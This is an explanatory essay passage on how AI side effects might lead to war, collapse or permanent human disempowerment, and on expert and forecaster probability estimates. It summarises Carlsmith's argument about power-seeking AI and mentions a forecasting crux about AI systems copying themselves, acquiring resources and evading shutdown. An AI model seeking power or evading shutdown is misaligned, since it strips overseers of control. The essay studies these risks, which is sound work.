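ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would severely weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats. This weakening is the main argument for treating war between great powers as a risk factor, and the argument applies even if no nuclear weapons are used.

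War makes cooperation harder. In 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Rivals can cooperate more easily when they are at peace. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox. The aftermath of a war may also help cooperation. Governments founded the United Nations in 1945 because of the Second World War, but they were able to do so because most of their countries still had working states.

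War also gives countries a reason to rush the development of dangerous technology. American scientists built the atomic bomb in about three years because they feared that Germany would get one first. Some of them had worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They correctly calculated that it would not, but people who fear losing a war are in a bad position to make such a judgement. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, partly because its officials assumed the Americans were cheating too.

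How much this matters depends on how dangerous the other technologies are. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports one estimate that the chance of extinction from engineered disease is "extremely low", and another, by Toby Ord, that it is 1 in 30 over the coming century. A war that raised this risk by half would add nearly 1.7 percentage points to it on Ord's estimate, but almost nothing on the lower one.

A commenter on the forum post *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* puts the direct risk of extinction from nuclear war at around one in a million over 100 years, but cites two models in which a full-scale nuclear war reduces the value of humanity's long-term future by 7 and 24 per cent. The commenter considers both figures too high.

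Finally, a war could lead to a lasting tyranny. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that totalitarian states have tended to weaken when a leader died, or when their people and officials compared their lives with those in freer countries. Under a single world government, people would have no freer countries to compare their lives with, and AI could make the government less dependent on loyal soldiers and police. Such a tyranny is possible, but a nuclear war seems unlikely to produce one, because it would probably leave no country strong enough to rule the rest. A war that one side won quickly, with much better AI and little damage to itself, would be more likely to.

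### Could people lose their influence for good without a war?

If AI gradually took over the work that gives people their influence, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the loss could be harder to reverse than a nuclear winter. Soot eventually falls out of the sky on its own, but no similar natural process would restore people's influence. The longer people depend on automated systems, the fewer will know how to manage without them.

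But permanence is a very strong claim. People without power have often gained it, as when workers and women won the vote. AI might weaken the leverage they used, but a world run by many competing AI systems could also be unstable, and its failures and rivalries could give people a chance to regain control. No society has yet lost control this way, so the case for permanence rests on theory.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing decisions to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people. People may still have the right to overrule the systems, the means to replace them and institutions that can change the arrangement. But all of these can exist on paper after they have stopped working in practice. For example, a power company that keeps trained operators and tests its manual controls every year could take its dam back from the AI within a day. If its last operator had retired twenty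 years earlier, the company would still own the dam and have the legal right to switch the AI off, but doing so might black out the country.

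## How likely is the whole chain?

No one appears to have published an estimate of the chance that planning AI's side effects will lead to war or collapse and then to the permanent loss of humanity's future. Rendall and colleagues describe several routes from AI to war, but they focus mainly on races between governments rather than side effects. Other researchers have estimated the chance of broader disasters, such as extinction caused by any kind of AI, or of single links in the chain, such as nuclear war. Those estimates set rough limits on the probability of the whole chain.

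### What AI researchers expect

The research organisation AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its main question about disaster, reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the newest round, from December 2024, the median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median a year earlier was 5 per cent. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, and about 10 per cent of recipients replied.

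A quarter of the answers were 1 per cent or less and another quarter were 25 per cent or more. Hanania concludes from this, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field can't agree on anything. Some researchers who have worked at leading AI companies are much more worried. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50 per cent, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70 per cent within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

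Someone who answers 10 per cent in the AI Impacts survey should give the chain from side effects to war a lower figure, because the 10 per cent also covers deliberate takeover, misuse and a peaceful loss of human influence. But this is only a rough upper limit, because a respondent might not count a war between two governments as caused by AI, even if AI had made it more likely.

### What forecasters expect

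Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave these chances of one that AI directly causes:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The word "directly" could again exclude a war that AI only helped to cause. The panel's figure for a catastrophe from any cause, 15 per cent by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, avoids this problem. Someone who accepts that figure can't consistently give a higher one to a war or collapse on this scale that begins with side effects. An existential catastrophe would be even less likely, because a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than 7 billion people alive.

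Some higher figures are based on a much looser definition of catastrophe. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results within five years. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, according to *New paper*, a forum post announcing the study.

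### Forecasts of war

In *Welcome to 2036*, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues surveyed nearly 450 experts on international politics for the Atlantic Council. According to Semafor, 70 per cent expected a conflict over Taiwan within ten years. In the previous year's survey, about 40 per cent expected a world war within ten years. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If everyone in the 70 per cent thought a conflict only slightly more likely than not, the average estimate of its probability could be well below 70 per cent.

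In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists gave a median probability of 5 per cent to a nuclear war that kills more than 10 million people by 2045, and superforecasters gave 1 per cent. Superforecasters are people whose past predictions, mostly about politics and economics, were unusually accurate. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median probability of human extinction through nuclear war by 2100 was 0.55 per cent among specialists and 0.074 per cent among superforecasters.

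These numbers allow a rough calculation for one version of the chain. Suppose that AI's side effects were responsible for one in five of these extinctions. That share is invented, and nobody has good data on the real one. The chance of extinction by this route would then be about 1 in 900 using the specialists' figure and 1 in 7,000 using the superforecasters'. The calculation leaves out wars without nuclear weapons, permanent collapse and any later disaster that a war made more likely, so the total could be considerably higher.

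### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to multiply out an argument of this kind. His argument concerns AI that seeks power, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened by 2070:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building advanced, planning, strategically aware AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
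| Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building attractive ones that will | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the steps gives about 5 per cent. He also tried low and high values for the steps, which gave results from about 1 to 40 per cent, and he says his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. In May 2022, a year after publishing the 5 per cent figure, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

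This estimate covers only power-seeking, so it can't be used for the risk from side effects. The 40 per cent for the fifth step, for example, would be hard to justify for a grid controller that lets its owners switch it off.

### What happens when links multiply

The argument from side effects has five links, counting the widespread use of powerful planning AI as the first. If each link has a 50 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a chance of about 3 per cent. At 80 per cent each, the chance is about 33 per cent. People who disagree only moderately about each link can therefore disagree by a factor of ten about the whole chain.

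Treating the links as independent makes the result too small, because they share causes. Suppose the coming decades are equally likely to be tense, with great powers racing each other, or calm. Each link has an 80 per cent chance in a tense world and a 20 per cent chance in a calm one. That averages 50 per cent per link, so multiplying the five averages gives 3 per cent again. The right answer is about 16 per cent, because a tense world makes all five links likely at once. If the first four links had happened, the world would almost certainly be tense, so the fifth would have about an 80 per cent chance.

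Carlsmith warns that people find it hard to imagine how much the earlier steps should change their minds about the later ones. The forecaster Nate Silver made a similar calculation in August 2015, when he described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50 per cent chance of surviving each one gave Trump about a 2 per cent chance overall. Trump's win doesn't prove the estimate wrong, but each stage he survived made him much more likely to survive the next.

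The opposite error is to find a story likely because it is detailed. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, though a break that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. A scenario such as Kasirzadeh's collapse in 2040 can have the same effect, because each extra detail makes it easier to picture even though it also makes it less likely to happen exactly as described.

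### Why several routes to war raise the total

The third link could hold in several ways. Side effects could contribute to war by making a rival fear decline, causing an incident that looks like an attack, or destabilising smaller states whose wars draw in great powers. If each route had an independent 5 per cent chance of leading to war, the chance of at least one war would be about 14 per cent. The whole chain would then be nearly three times as likely as it would be with only one route.

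Shared causes have the opposite effect here and lower the total. If all three routes led to war only in the same tense decade, the total would stay close to 5 per cent, because the second and third routes would mostly lead to a war that the first would have started anyway.

### Do these figures mean anything?

There is a strong case that numerical estimates of this risk mean very little. No AI has ever caused a catastrophe on this scale, so there is no past frequency to base an estimate on. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, called a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but he also said that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Some of the 50 Nordic researchers in a newspaper survey also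 said too little was known to give a number, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Three mathematics professors in the same survey gave 60 to 80 per cent.

The wording of a question can also change the answer. In the latest round of AI Impacts' survey, the median date for a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. The median date for a 50% chance of full automation of every occupation was 2098, even though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such effects among the well-documented problems of expert surveys.

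People may also anchor on whatever numbers a question brings to mind. In an experiment that accompanied the 2022 tournament, college graduates who answered in percentages put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 5 per cent. Others, who answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events, gave a median of about 1 in 15 million.

The estimates may also depend on who answers. Before a Harvard event on AI risk began, its audience gave a median of about 50 per cent, ten times the median of AI researchers in 2023, though the two groups were asked slightly different questions. Carlsmith admits that he mostly discusses the subject with people who already worry about it. Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues checked AI Impacts' 2023 survey for this bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. Within each group, though, the more worried researchers may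 still have been more likely to reply.

The best argument for using the figures anyway is that governments and companies have to act on some estimate of the risk, even if they never state one. A government that does nothing about a risk is treating it as small. Carlsmith gives numbers mostly so that other people can see exactly where they disagree with him, which would be harder if he used a phrase such as "significant risk". The precise figure may also matter less than it seems. One reader of Hanania's essay comments that a 2 per cent and a 17 per cent chance of extinction call for very similar policies. Estimates of how much something changes the risk may also be more trustworthy than estimates of the risk itself. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the risk is 1 or 10 per cent can still have good reasons to think that rapid progress makes it several times larger.

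### Experts and practised forecasters

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 2 per cent. For human extinction caused by AI, the experts' median was 3 per cent and the superforecasters' was 0.4 per cent.

The superforecasters have done badly on AI, which weakens the case for preferring their figures because of their general record. They gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems did so in July 2025. The experts were also too cautious about several other tests of AI, though less so than the superforecasters. Respondents to AI Impacts' surveys have also brought forward their date for machines that could do every task, from 2061 in the 2016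 survey to 2042 in the latest one.

People who misjudge what AI can do may still be right about whether it will cause a catastrophe. The tournament's organisers found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Experts have also expected AI to change society faster than it did. In 2016, Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ and train them. Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's test results, and some enthusiasts have overestimated how quickly those results would change people's work. If both mistakes continue, the start of the chain is more likely than forecasters think, but people will have longer than those enthusiasts expect to prevent the rest.

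### Where informed people disagree most

Experts and superforecasters largely agree that AI will probably do serious damage. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2050. The median superforecaster gave a 70 per cent chance. They most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

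The two groups disagree about whether such damage would grow into a worldwide catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the experts thought this was about six times as likely as the superforecasters did. Their views on whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction were fairly similar. Based on the medians, extinction was about a quarter as likely as catastrophe for the experts and a fifth as likely for the superforecasters. This comparison is crude, and the tournament covered every kind of AI disaster, but it suggests that the groups disagree most about the second and third links, in which damage spreads through a society and then leads to war or collapse. In the 2026 panel, some forecasters expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity could die, and others were less confident of this.

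*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI to look for evidence that would settle their disagreement. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12 per cent, while the worried group's was 20 per cent, and weeks of discussion hardly changed either. One of the most useful observations they identified was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, by 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. The groups were much closer on whether AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years, at 30 and 40 per cent, so much of their dispute was about how soon the danger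 would arrive.

How people respond to the first serious accident would be the most informative evidence about side effects. Suppose that an AI controller blacks out a large region for a week. If governments found the cause, imposed rules and had fewer such failures afterwards, even as more companies used AI, worried experts would have reason to lower their estimates. If blackouts kept recurring because companies couldn't manage without the systems, sceptics would have reason to raise theirs. An accident that crossed a border between rivals would test the link to war, by showing whether the two governments accepted an innocent explanation before their forces moved. IST's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, a joint project with the forecasting site Metaculus, asks whether the United States or China will have built a neural network into its nuclear command systems before 2028. That sign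 could appear sooner than such accidents, though the answer may not become public until years later.
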